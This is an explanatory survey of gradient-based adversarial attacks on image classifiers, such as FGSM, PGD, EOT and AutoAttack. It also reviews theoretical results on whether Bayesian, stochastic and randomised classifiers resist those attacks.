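# Probabilistic classifiers and gradient-based adversarial attacks

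## What a probabilistic classifier is and how gradient attacks work

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. People often cannot tell the changed image from the original. Attackers usually calculate how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each pixel, then change every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The list of those responses is the gradient, and an attack that uses it is a gradient-based attack.

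Some researchers have hoped that probabilistic classifiers would resist such attacks, either because averaging over many networks smooths out the quirks of each one or because a classifier that draws random numbers offers no fixed target. The averaging idea is about as old as the subject. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, mention "insufficient model averaging" among the explanations then in circulation and reject it, since in their view averaging models does not make them significantly less vulnerable. Ten years later, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, dispute the robustness of Bayesian networks, which a growing body of papers had taken as a known fact and built on.

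### Which classifiers count as probabilistic

Nearly every neural classifier outputs numbers that look like probabilities. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z_k for class k, and the softmax function turns the K scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

This alone does not make a classifier probabilistic in the sense used here. Its weights are fixed, so it is an ordinary function of the pixels, and the same image always gives the same numbers. The classifiers that people have made special claims about do something more.

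A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of a single setting. Before training this distribution is the prior; once the training data have been taken into account it is the posterior. To classify an image, the network averages the softmax outputs of many weight settings θ_1, …, θ_S drawn from the posterior:

p(k | x) ≈ (1/S) · [p(k | x, θ_1) + … + p(k | x, θ_S)]

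The average is the posterior predictive mean. Nobody can compute a neural network's posterior exactly, so the draws come from an approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampling method that specialists consider the gold standard, works only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights, according to Feng and colleagues. For larger networks, people fit a simpler distribution to the posterior and draw from that.

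A stochastic classifier draws fresh random numbers r each time someone queries it:

label(x) = the class k with the largest p(k | x, r), with a new r for every query

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) defines the general case as a random function whose output at x is a random variable, with repeated queries at x giving independent draws of it. The randomness may come from noise added to the image, dropout (switching off parts of the network at random), random cropping and resizing, or sampling the label from the softmax probabilities instead of choosing the most probable one. The definition also covers a classifier whose output reaches the user over a noisy connection.

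A generative classifier works the other way round. It has a model p(x | k) of how images of each class arise, together with the frequency p(k) of each class, and it gets the label from Bayes' theorem:

p(k | x) = p(x | k) p(k) / [p(x | 1) p(1) + … + p(x | K) p(K)]

The division removes information about how improbable the image is overall. Suppose two classes are equally common, and an image has density 10⁻⁴⁰ under the first and 10⁻⁴² under the second. The image is very improbable under both models, yet the formula gives the first class a probability of 99%. The denominator still indicates that the image is unusual, but a classifier that reports only the label doesn't use that information.

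### The decision boundary

A probabilistic classifier normally chooses the class with the highest probability, and this step creates a boundary. Take an image that the classifier assigns to class c, and let b(x) be the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the set of points where b(x) = 0 the boundary, and crossing it changes the label from c to another class. This boundary must exist if the scores change continuously and the classifier uses more than one label. Making the probabilities less extreme does not remove it. A classifier that moves gently from 51% to 49% changes its label just as abruptly as one that jumps from 99% to 1%.

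Drawing 100 weight settings from a posterior, storing them, and averaging the outputs of the same 100 networks for every image gives a deterministic function. It is equivalent to a single large network with 100 branches and fixed weights, so it has an ordinary decision boundary and an ordinary gradient (for probabilities, the average of the branches' gradients). The boundary may differ from that of any single branch, and is perhaps better, but it does not change from one evaluation to the next. Feng and colleagues base a test on this. If a Bayesian network seems to resist attack, one can fix a few weight draws and attack the resulting deterministic network.

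The decision boundary moves between queries only if the classifier makes fresh random draws for each query, and averaging over those draws keeps the movement small. If the probability of the true class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across single draws, the average of 10 fresh draws has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the average of 100 has one of 0.02. The label is then uncertain only for inputs whose leading classes are nearly tied.

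### What the attacker knows and may do

The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. For random classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values that will be drawn. Similarly, Feng and colleagues give the attacker of a Bayesian network the model and as many samples from the posterior as the attacker wants. A black-box attacker has much less information, sometimes only the labels the classifier returns.

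The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The L-infinity measure limits the change to each pixel to ε, while L2 limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, common L-infinity budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justify limiting each pixel separately on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so smaller changes should not affect a classifier's output.

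Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. It is only an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the share of inputs that no permitted change would cause the classifier to mislabel, because an attack can miss a change that works. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high robust accuracy can result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that standard testing cannot distinguish the two.

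The effect of an attack on a random classifier also depends on whether the attacker chooses the perturbation before or after the random draw. An attacker who chooses before the draw maximises the average loss, while one who sees the draw can maximise the loss each time, which does at least as much damage. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses before the draw. The formula for adversarial risk in *PopSkipJump* puts the maximum inside the average, so strictly it describes an attacker who sees the draw.

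### One step and many steps

Gradient attacks need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which is small when the true class y has high probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's effect, so every pixel moves by the full ε.

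A linear classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose it sorts 28-by-28 images, which have 784 pixels, into two classes. The logit of the true class is a weighted sum of the pixels, each weight has size 0.05 (some positive, some negative), and for one image the logit is 3. The probability of the true class is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92, from 3 to −0.92. The probability of the true class falls to about 0.28, and the predicted label flips.

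Random noise of the same size barely changes the logit. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the logit typically shifts by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The aimed perturbation shifts it 28 times as far. The aimed shift equals ε times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image even if the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on real digits, using a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. FGSM is exact for such a model, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more.

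Goodfellow and colleagues' further claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, has been disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed network outputs along the line from an image to its FGSM version and found more non-linearity there than along random lines. This finding doesn't refute the argument that many small changes add up, but it weakens the assumption that a gradient measured at the original image is still accurate after one big step.

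Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures it again after every small step. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each update is

x_next = Proj[x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_now, y))]

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Proj brings the image back into the permitted region. For an L-infinity budget the projection is simple: clip each pixel so that it lies within ε of its original value (and between 0 and 1). In the linear example PGD would gain nothing, since the gradient is the same everywhere. On a real network it can gain a great deal. Feng and colleagues attacked an ordinary four-layer convolutional network for digits with ε = 0.3, and it kept 37% accuracy under FGSM but about 1% under 40 steps of PGD.

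PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their defence, adversarial training, runs PGD on the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, so that training minimises the worst loss within the budget. Feng and colleagues judge that only robustness results based on adversarial training have held up over time at the usual budgets.

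### Aiming at a random classifier

If the classifier draws new random numbers at every query, a single gradient describes a single draw, and the next draw may respond differently. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over many draws before each step. Feng and colleagues state it as the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction, here in its one-step form:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(E[p(· | x, r)], y))

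The attacker runs the classifier with, say, ten draws of r, averages the ten probability vectors, computes the loss of that average and differentiates it. The same method works for Bayesian neural networks, with draws of the weights instead of r.

Averaging the loss gradients of individual draws is a different attack from taking the loss gradient of the mean prediction, and for convex losses such as cross-entropy, Feng and colleagues call it weaker. Suppose one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The gradient of −log p contains the factor 1/p, so averaging the loss gradients weights the gradient of the second draw's probability 99 times as heavily as the first's, even though the second draw already misclassifies the input and pushing it further achieves nothing. The gradient of the mean prediction weights both equally. The two attacks are often confused,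 partly because both are called EOT. Croce and Hein (2020), for example, use the name in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* for averaging 20 gradients at the same point. Confusing the two is also one of the errors later found when published attacks on Bayesian networks were rerun.

### When the gradient is useless

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. For example, suppose the earlier linear classifier outputs 1 if the logit is positive and 0 otherwise, instead of a probability. The output is constant on each side of the boundary, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and robust accuracy looks perfect. But the earlier perturbation still lowers the logit by 3.92 and flips the label.

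Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish several causes. A step with no proper derivative, like the hard output above, shatters the gradient. Randomness at prediction time makes a single gradient a poor estimate. Very deep computations can make gradients vanish or explode. The gradient is also zero when a softmax's top probability rounds to 1, and a theorem about Bayesian networks shows that averaging over weights makes gradients vanish in an idealised limit. Adversarial examples may still exist in all of these cases.

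Masking can be detected because it makes weaker attacks outperform stronger ones. In the linear example, the aimed perturbation had 28 times the effect of random noise, so if random sampling within the budget (Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 points or more) finds adversarial examples that gradient steps miss, the gradients are unreliable. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, since it can do everything the one-step attack can. A white-box attacker, with full knowledge of the model, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker who sees only outputs. Finally, success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker could then replace the whole image.

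Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Better-aimed attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

It became common to check a defence for these signs and, if there were none, to conclude that it was free of masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that they do not. Passing every check therefore proves little, although failing one is still good evidence of masking. The paper studies defences that inject noise into the network, so its warning is especially relevant to stochastic classifiers.

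### AutoAttack and current testing

Many bad evaluations come from badly tuned attacks, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid manual tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. The first version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the second uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

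AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported on 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points on 13 of them. Results on one network show why AutoAttack combines several attacks. The network had 79.28% accuracy on clean images, and its designers reported 52.4% under attack. FAB did not fool it once. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 40%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 20%, so by the signs above the network masks its gradients.

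The standard settings need changes for random classifiers. Croce and Hein average over 20 passes in Auto-PGD and Square Attack, and they leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw may reverse the misclassification. They present the ensemble as a minimal test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

It is still the default in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as a response to a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues call for diverse attacks, evidence that the attacks have converged, and adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around the particular defence. A fixed ensemble can meet the first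 two requirements but not the third, which may be the most important one for an unusual classifier.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) trims the protocol by dropping FAB, taking 40 steps instead of 100 and testing a quarter of the images, which gives accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds automated tests that screen for masking, partly by comparing white-box with black-box results. On the ten CIFAR-10 models it took from RobustBench, robust accuracy ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%, which gives an idea of what deterministic defences achieve at a budget of 8/255.

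Scionis and colleagues object to testing at a single budget. They compute how the accuracy of 30 robust models falls as the budget grows, and find that the curves can cross. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. They also tested their own attack ensembles on 13 models that they had not used to choose the ensembles. On 10 of these models under L-infinity and 12 under L2, the ensembles came at least as close to the best known attack as AutoAttack did.

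Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result that all of them together achieved. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A tester using the second library would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

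## Proofs that averaging over weights cancels the gradient

An attacker of a Bayesian neural network works with a gradient averaged over many weight settings. If the networks in that average disagree about which way a pixel should move, their gradients partly cancel. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that in an idealised limit they cancel completely. Their theorem is

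⟨∇ₓ L(x, w)⟩ = 0 for almost every x on the data manifold

where w stands for the weights and the angle brackets for the average over the posterior.

The data manifold is the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. The images that look like digits form a subset with far fewer dimensions, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room.

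### The gradient that points off the manifold

The argument begins with a result that applies to both Bayesian and non-Bayesian networks. Carbone and colleagues draw on earlier work on gradient descent, which shows that an overparametrised network (one with far more weights than it needs) reaches zero loss everywhere on the data manifold if it trains to convergence on unlimited data. Since the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, it does not change along it, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the manifold.

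If the manifold had the full 784 dimensions around some image, there would be no direction perpendicular to it. The loss would be zero in a ball around the image, and an attack that stayed inside the ball would fail. A fully trained network can therefore be vulnerable at an image only if the manifold has fewer dimensions than the pixel space near that image. Carbone and colleagues point out that the converse doesn't hold, because a low-dimensional manifold can contain many images at which the network is not vulnerable.

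### Cancellation in pairs

Training data constrain a network only where the data lie. For example, if all the data in a plane with coordinates a and b lie on the horizontal axis, where b = 0, the functions a + 2b and a − 2b agree on every possible data point, but their slopes perpendicular to the axis are +2 and −2.

For any fully trained network with perpendicular gradient v at the image under attack, Carbone and colleagues construct a partner whose perpendicular gradient there is −v. They add to the network's function a smooth bump that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around the image, with a slope that changes v to −v. Because the network is overparametrised, some weight setting w′ represents the new function. The two networks fit the data equally well, so they have the same likelihood. If the prior is flat, they also have the same posterior weight, because the posterior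 is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Their perpendicular gradients then average to zero.

The assumptions are strong. The manifold must be smooth almost everywhere, the data unlimited, and the network large enough to represent any function the proof constructs. Every network in the average must have reached zero loss. The average must be over the true posterior, not an approximation, and the prior must be flat, although Carbone and colleagues also allow a wide Gaussian.

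Even if all of this is granted, the pairing does not prove that the gradients cancel. It shows only that a partner exists for one attacked image at a time, and the partner may be a different network for the next image. For the gradients to cancel, the set of all weight settings with perpendicular gradient v must have the same total posterior probability as the set with −v. A flat prior over weights does not guarantee this, since one function may correspond to many more weight settings than another. If 90% of the posterior had slope +2 in the example above and 10% had slope −2, the average would be 1.6.

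Taken literally, the assumption of zero loss also leaves no perpendicular gradient to cancel. Cross-entropy and squared error are never negative, so a smooth loss that is exactly zero at some image is at its minimum there, and its gradient is zero in every direction. This is true of each network on its own, without any averaging. The pairing argument is therefore needed only for the logits, or for networks whose loss is small but not zero. With two classes and a probability p for the true class, the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of that class's logit, so at p = 0.999 it is a thousandth the size of the logit gradient. This scaling doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient.

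The theorem is about the average of the networks' loss gradients, whereas the stronger attack described earlier differentiates the loss of the average prediction. In the limit these gradients are the same, because all the networks agree on the manifold, but away from the limit they can differ. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 with slope +0.9, and another gives it 0.1 with slope −0.1. Dividing each slope by its probability gives +1 and −1, so the average loss gradient is zero. But the average probability has a slope of 0.4, which an attacker who differentiates the average prediction can follow.

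### How near a real network is to the limit

Carbone and colleagues looked for the predicted cancellation in finite networks. On the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, they varied the network width from 32 to 512 neurons and the number of training points from 5,000 to 15,000. The average gradient shrank as both grew. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the components of the gradient shrank as the researchers averaged over more posterior draws, and settled near zero at about 100 draws. Single networks had much larger gradients.

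The shrinking of the averaged gradient with more draws is weaker evidence of cancellation than it looks, because the average of any vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. If the gradients were independent noise around a small common direction, going from 1 draw to 100 would cut the noise by a factor of ten and leave the common direction unchanged. The important question is whether the averaged gradient is still useful to an attacker once more draws no longer shrink it.

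Carbone and colleagues note that FGSM could still work if the entries of the average gradient become tiny but keep meaningful signs, and they tested this by running attacks. Feng and colleagues later traced the favourable results to errors in the attack code. They do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they observe that it does not seem to support the empirical phenomenon.

Carbone and colleagues also say that the limit is never reached in practice and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it, though they suggest high accuracy as a possible indicator. They expect approximations of the posterior that take less computation to give some protection, but without any guarantee. They expect none from the bootstrap, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data. Resampling makes the networks differ along the manifold, but the gradients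 cancel only if the networks differ in directions off it.

### The Gaussian-process version

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2025) describes the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. This longer paper, by the same team, proves a version of the conjecture using a different method.

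They use Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function K(x, x′), also called a kernel, determines how closely the values at two inputs move together. A Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights turns into a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The gain is an explicit formula for the posterior mean:

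m(x) = c₁ K(x, x₁) + … + c_N K(x, x_N)

The coefficients depend on the N training inputs and their labels but not on x.

Suppose K depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, so that K(x, x′) = g(x · x′). The slope of K(x, xᵢ) in a direction v is then g′(x · xᵢ) times v · xᵢ. If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then v · xᵢ is zero for every i. Every term in the slope of m(x) in direction v is therefore zero, and so is their sum. A similar calculation works for kernels that depend on the distance between the inputs, and for the kernels of infinitely wide fully connected and convolutional networks.

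This proof does not require partner networks, a flat prior or unlimited data. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the result for the perpendicular part of the gradient holds for any number of training points. The part along the manifold vanishes only if the network's loss is small across the whole manifold.

The perpendicular result holds even with no training points. Under these assumptions, the perpendicular slope at a point of the subspace is uncorrelated with the function's values anywhere on the subspace, and uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. Training data on the subspace therefore carry no information about that slope, so the slope keeps its prior distribution, which is symmetric around zero. The slope of an untrained network has the same distribution, so a vanishing average perpendicular gradient does not indicate that a network has learnt anything about resisting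 attacks. Individual networks drawn from the posterior can also have large perpendicular gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of the gradient generally does not vanish, and they claim robustness only in expectation.

The main limitation of the new proof is that it assumes the data manifold is a linear subspace. Any weighted sum of two members of a linear subspace is also a member, so an equal blend of a 3 and a 7 would have to count as a possible digit, and so would the negative of a 3. Bortolussi and colleagues argue, without proving it, that the result should often hold approximately on curved manifolds too, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence the prediction. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with a kernel that depends on distance, a training point at angle θ from the test point contributes to the slope perpendicular to the circle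 with a factor of 1 − cos θ. This factor is 0.005 for a point 0.1 away along the arc and 2 for a point on the opposite side, so the approximation is good if the kernel becomes small before the manifold bends much.

They also measured the effect in a toy problem that satisfies the assumption, where the data lie on a diagonal line in a plane. They trained Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and ordinary networks with stochastic gradient descent, and averaged the size of the perpendicular gradient over 70 points on the line. The noise level σ is the standard deviation that the Bayesian model assumes for the observations.

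| Training method | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Gradient descent | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The widest Bayesian networks have perpendicular gradients about 3 to 9 times smaller than the ordinary network of the same width, so averaging does seem to reduce the gradient here. But the ordinary network's gradient also falls with width, the decline at σ = 0.4 is not steady, and at 512 neurons none of the gradients is zero. The test problem also has just two input dimensions, and its data fit the theorem exactly.

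### From a zero gradient to robustness

Carbone and colleagues' theorem covers only the gradient at points on the manifold, so it does not support their conclusion that in the limit "any gradient-based attack will be ineffective". An attack can leave the manifold. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and that point almost surely lies off the manifold if the manifold has fewer dimensions than the pixel space. In Bortolussi and colleagues' plot for their diagonal line, the Gaussian process's perpendicular gradient was exactly zero on the line and non-zero away from it.

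A small example tests the inference from "the average gradient is zero" to "the classifier is robust". Let d be a shift perpendicular to the manifold, and let the posterior consist of two equally likely networks whose logits for the true class are

1 + d − 3d² and 1 − d − 3d²

At d = 0 both networks' logits are 1, and the mean probability of the true class is 0.73. There, one network's probability rises with d exactly as fast as the other's falls, so the gradient of the mean is zero and FGSM with the exact average leaves the input unchanged.

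The term −3d² lowers both logits whichever way the attacker moves. At d = 1 the logits are −1 and −3, and the mean probability is 0.16. The gradient of the mean probability is already about −0.13 at d = 0.1. An attack that starts at a random point on either side of zero can therefore follow the gradient to a lower mean probability.

The label changes at d = 0.58, where the mean probability is exactly 0.5. Each network alone would change its label at a shift of 0.43 in its weaker direction, so averaging forces the attacker to go about a third further. A tester who relied on the gradient at d = 0 would wrongly conclude that no gradient attack works at any budget.

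FGSM itself usually succeeds here if the attacker estimates the average from a limited number of draws. With ten draws, the two networks appear five times each with probability about 25%. In every other case the estimated gradient is nonzero, and a step of size 1 in either direction flips the label. With eleven draws a tie is impossible, so FGSM always succeeds.

A classifier is easier to attack when its input has many dimensions. Let d be a weighted sum of the changes to 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.05 as in the linear classifier of the previous section. Changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction moves d by 39.2 × ε, so an ε of 0.015, a twentieth of the usual MNIST budget, is enough to reach the boundary.

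The example is a counterexample to an inference, not a model of the limiting posterior. In the limit, there would be infinitely many networks, all giving the true class a probability of 1 on the manifold. The theorem neither implies nor rules out that these networks share a downward curve.

In some cases, one can prove by other means that no perpendicular shift changes the label. One example is a Gaussian process whose training points lie on a linear subspace, with the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. A perpendicular shift of size d adds d² to the squared distance from every training point, so it multiplies each kernel value, and therefore the posterior mean, by exp(−d²/2ℓ²). At d = ℓ the mean has shrunk to 61% of its original value, but it never changes sign. If the label is the sign of the mean, an attacker can therefore change it only by moving along the subspace.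 The classifier is robust to all perpendicular attacks, including those that don't use gradients. This robustness follows from the shape of the kernel, and a zero gradient alone would not guarantee it. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network (one whose neurons set negative values to zero) also depends on the length of x, which a perpendicular shift increases, and with that kernel a large enough shift can change the sign.

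### Conditions for having no adversarial examples at all

Two years before the theorem of Carbone and colleagues, Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, had proved something that does not mention gradients. They consider two classes and a Bayesian network whose output is a continuous function of the image, and they call a prediction confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε. (Here ε is a confidence threshold, for example 0.1, and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

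The proofs require the network to have the same invariances as the data. If rotating or slightly deforming an image never changes its true label, it must not change the network's output either. The network must also classify its training images correctly and with complete certainty, and by invariance it then does the same for all permitted transformations of them. Since the output is continuous, each of these images has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct.

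They also require the network to be uncertain outside the balls. They measure uncertainty by the mutual information between the weights and the label, which is high when networks drawn from the posterior disagree. Outside the balls, it must exceed the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, which is about 0.47 bits for ε = 0.1. Mutual information can't be larger than the entropy of the prediction, so for this ε the predicted probability must lie between 10% and 90%.

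The theorem follows because every image is either inside a ball, where the network is right, or outside all the balls, where it is not confident. The network is therefore never both confident and wrong.

Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the classifier is confident about it, a narrower definition than most attack experiments use. If an attacker lowers the probability of the true class from 1 to 0.4 and flips the label, the result doesn't meet their definition. The theorem therefore protects a classifier that refuses to answer when it is unsure. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the balls, so a very small perturbation could move an image out of its ball and make the classifier refuse to answer.

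A dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class, shows why both requirements are necessary. A rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both, but unless it is Bayesian, it may still make confident mistakes on points far from the spheres. A Bayesian neural network without the invariance makes no confident mistakes, but it rejects almost every input except its training points. Gal and Smith regard such a model as trivially robust, and note that a nearest-neighbour classifier with a strict distance threshold has the same defect.

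One can write down the invariance for spheres but not for photographs of cats and dogs, and Gal and Smith concede that it is very difficult to define the transformations that leave real labels unchanged. Carbone and colleagues make this their main objection, since checking the condition would mean checking that the network respects every symmetry of the data. The uncertainty requirement is no easier to verify, because it applies to every point in pixel space outside the balls. It also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since little remains to prove once a network is uncertain wherever it is not guaranteed to be right.

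Gal and Smith say that their proof is not an existence proof and that not every Bayesian network or Gaussian process could meet its conditions, because the uncertainty has to grow fast enough with distance from the data. The exponential kernel above is a favourable case, since its mean fades and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They cite a network with sine activations that approaches this kernel as the network widens. Dropout, a popular approximation to the posterior that takes little compute, does worse. They found "holes" in its uncertainty, regions far from the training data where the network was still confident, and used them to generate meaningless images that the network classified with high confidence.

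Two papers from 2025 account for the attacker when computing the posterior. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains an approximate posterior on perturbed inputs, which the model treats as random, and penalises it for moving away from the prior. The method is related to adversarial training and produces a "robust posterior". *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also defines a robust posterior and proves bounds on its loss on new data, with and without an attacker, as well as bounds for the standard posterior. These bounds do not rely on gradients cancelling, but they apply to linear regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

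## Proofs about randomised and smoothed classifiers

Some proofs about randomised classifiers bound robust accuracy directly, without using gradients, so they hold against every attack within the budget. The simplest concerns a game with two classifiers.

### A coin toss between two classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B both label an image correctly. One small perturbation fools A, a different one fools B, and no permitted perturbation fools both. Alone, each classifier has a robust accuracy of zero on this image. Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin at each query to choose which classifier answers. An attacker who must choose the perturbation before the toss can fool only one classifier, so the expected robust accuracy rises to 50%. An attacker who sees the toss first always succeeds. An attacker who can retry almost always succeeds too, because ten attempts all fail only about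 once in a thousand times.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out when such mixing helps. They name the effect after matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player always loses. The matching penny gap at an input is the share of classifiers that an attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The adversarial risk is the error rate under the strongest possible attack, and they prove that

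risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

The gap is never negative, so a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. The mixture beats its best member only if the gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

One of their examples has four possible inputs. One input has label 1 and makes up half the data, and the other three have label 0 and make up a sixth each. No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. Two linear classifiers reach 1/3, and choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the risk to 1/4. This is because the gap is 1/2 at one of the label-0 inputs, which makes up a sixth of the data, so the average falls by 1/12.

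In the paper's most extreme example, the attacker can move an input anywhere within a circle of radius ε. Each classifier's boundary is a straight line that touches the circle at one point, and no two lines touch it at the same point. The attacker can fool any given classifier by moving to its point, so each has a risk of 1. Drawing a classifier at random from the infinite family gives a risk of 0, since any one move fools at most one member. Classifiers with parallel boundaries are the opposite extreme. If two of these are vulnerable at an input, one perturbation fools both, so the gap is zero and mixing them gains nothing. Noise that only shifts a boundary back and forth produces classifiers of this kind.

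A Bayesian neural network averages outputs rather than choosing one classifier by coin toss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a random mixture is never worse than its worst member, and construct a case where an averaged ensemble is worse than its worst member. This can happen even without an attacker. Suppose two images both belong to class 1, and a positive logit means class 1. Classifier A gives them logits of −3 and 1, and B gives them 1 and −3. Each classifier gets one image right, so choosing between them by coin toss gives the right answer half the time. The average logit is −1 for both images, so the averaged classifier is always wrong.

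### Why a deterministic classifier can do as well

With two classes, let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier outputs 1. Each threshold α between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 exactly when h(x) > α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that at least one of these threshold classifiers has an adversarial risk no higher than the random classifier's.

To see why, take an image with label 0, and suppose the highest value of h that an attacker can reach within the budget is 0.7. The random classifier then errs with probability 0.7. The same perturbation fools every threshold classifier with α below 0.7, which is 70% of them, and no perturbation within the budget fools the rest. For an image with label 1, the argument is the same except that the attacker makes h as low as possible. The random classifier's risk is therefore the average of the threshold classifiers'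 risks (or higher, if h has certain discontinuities), so at least one threshold classifier must do as well as the random one or better.

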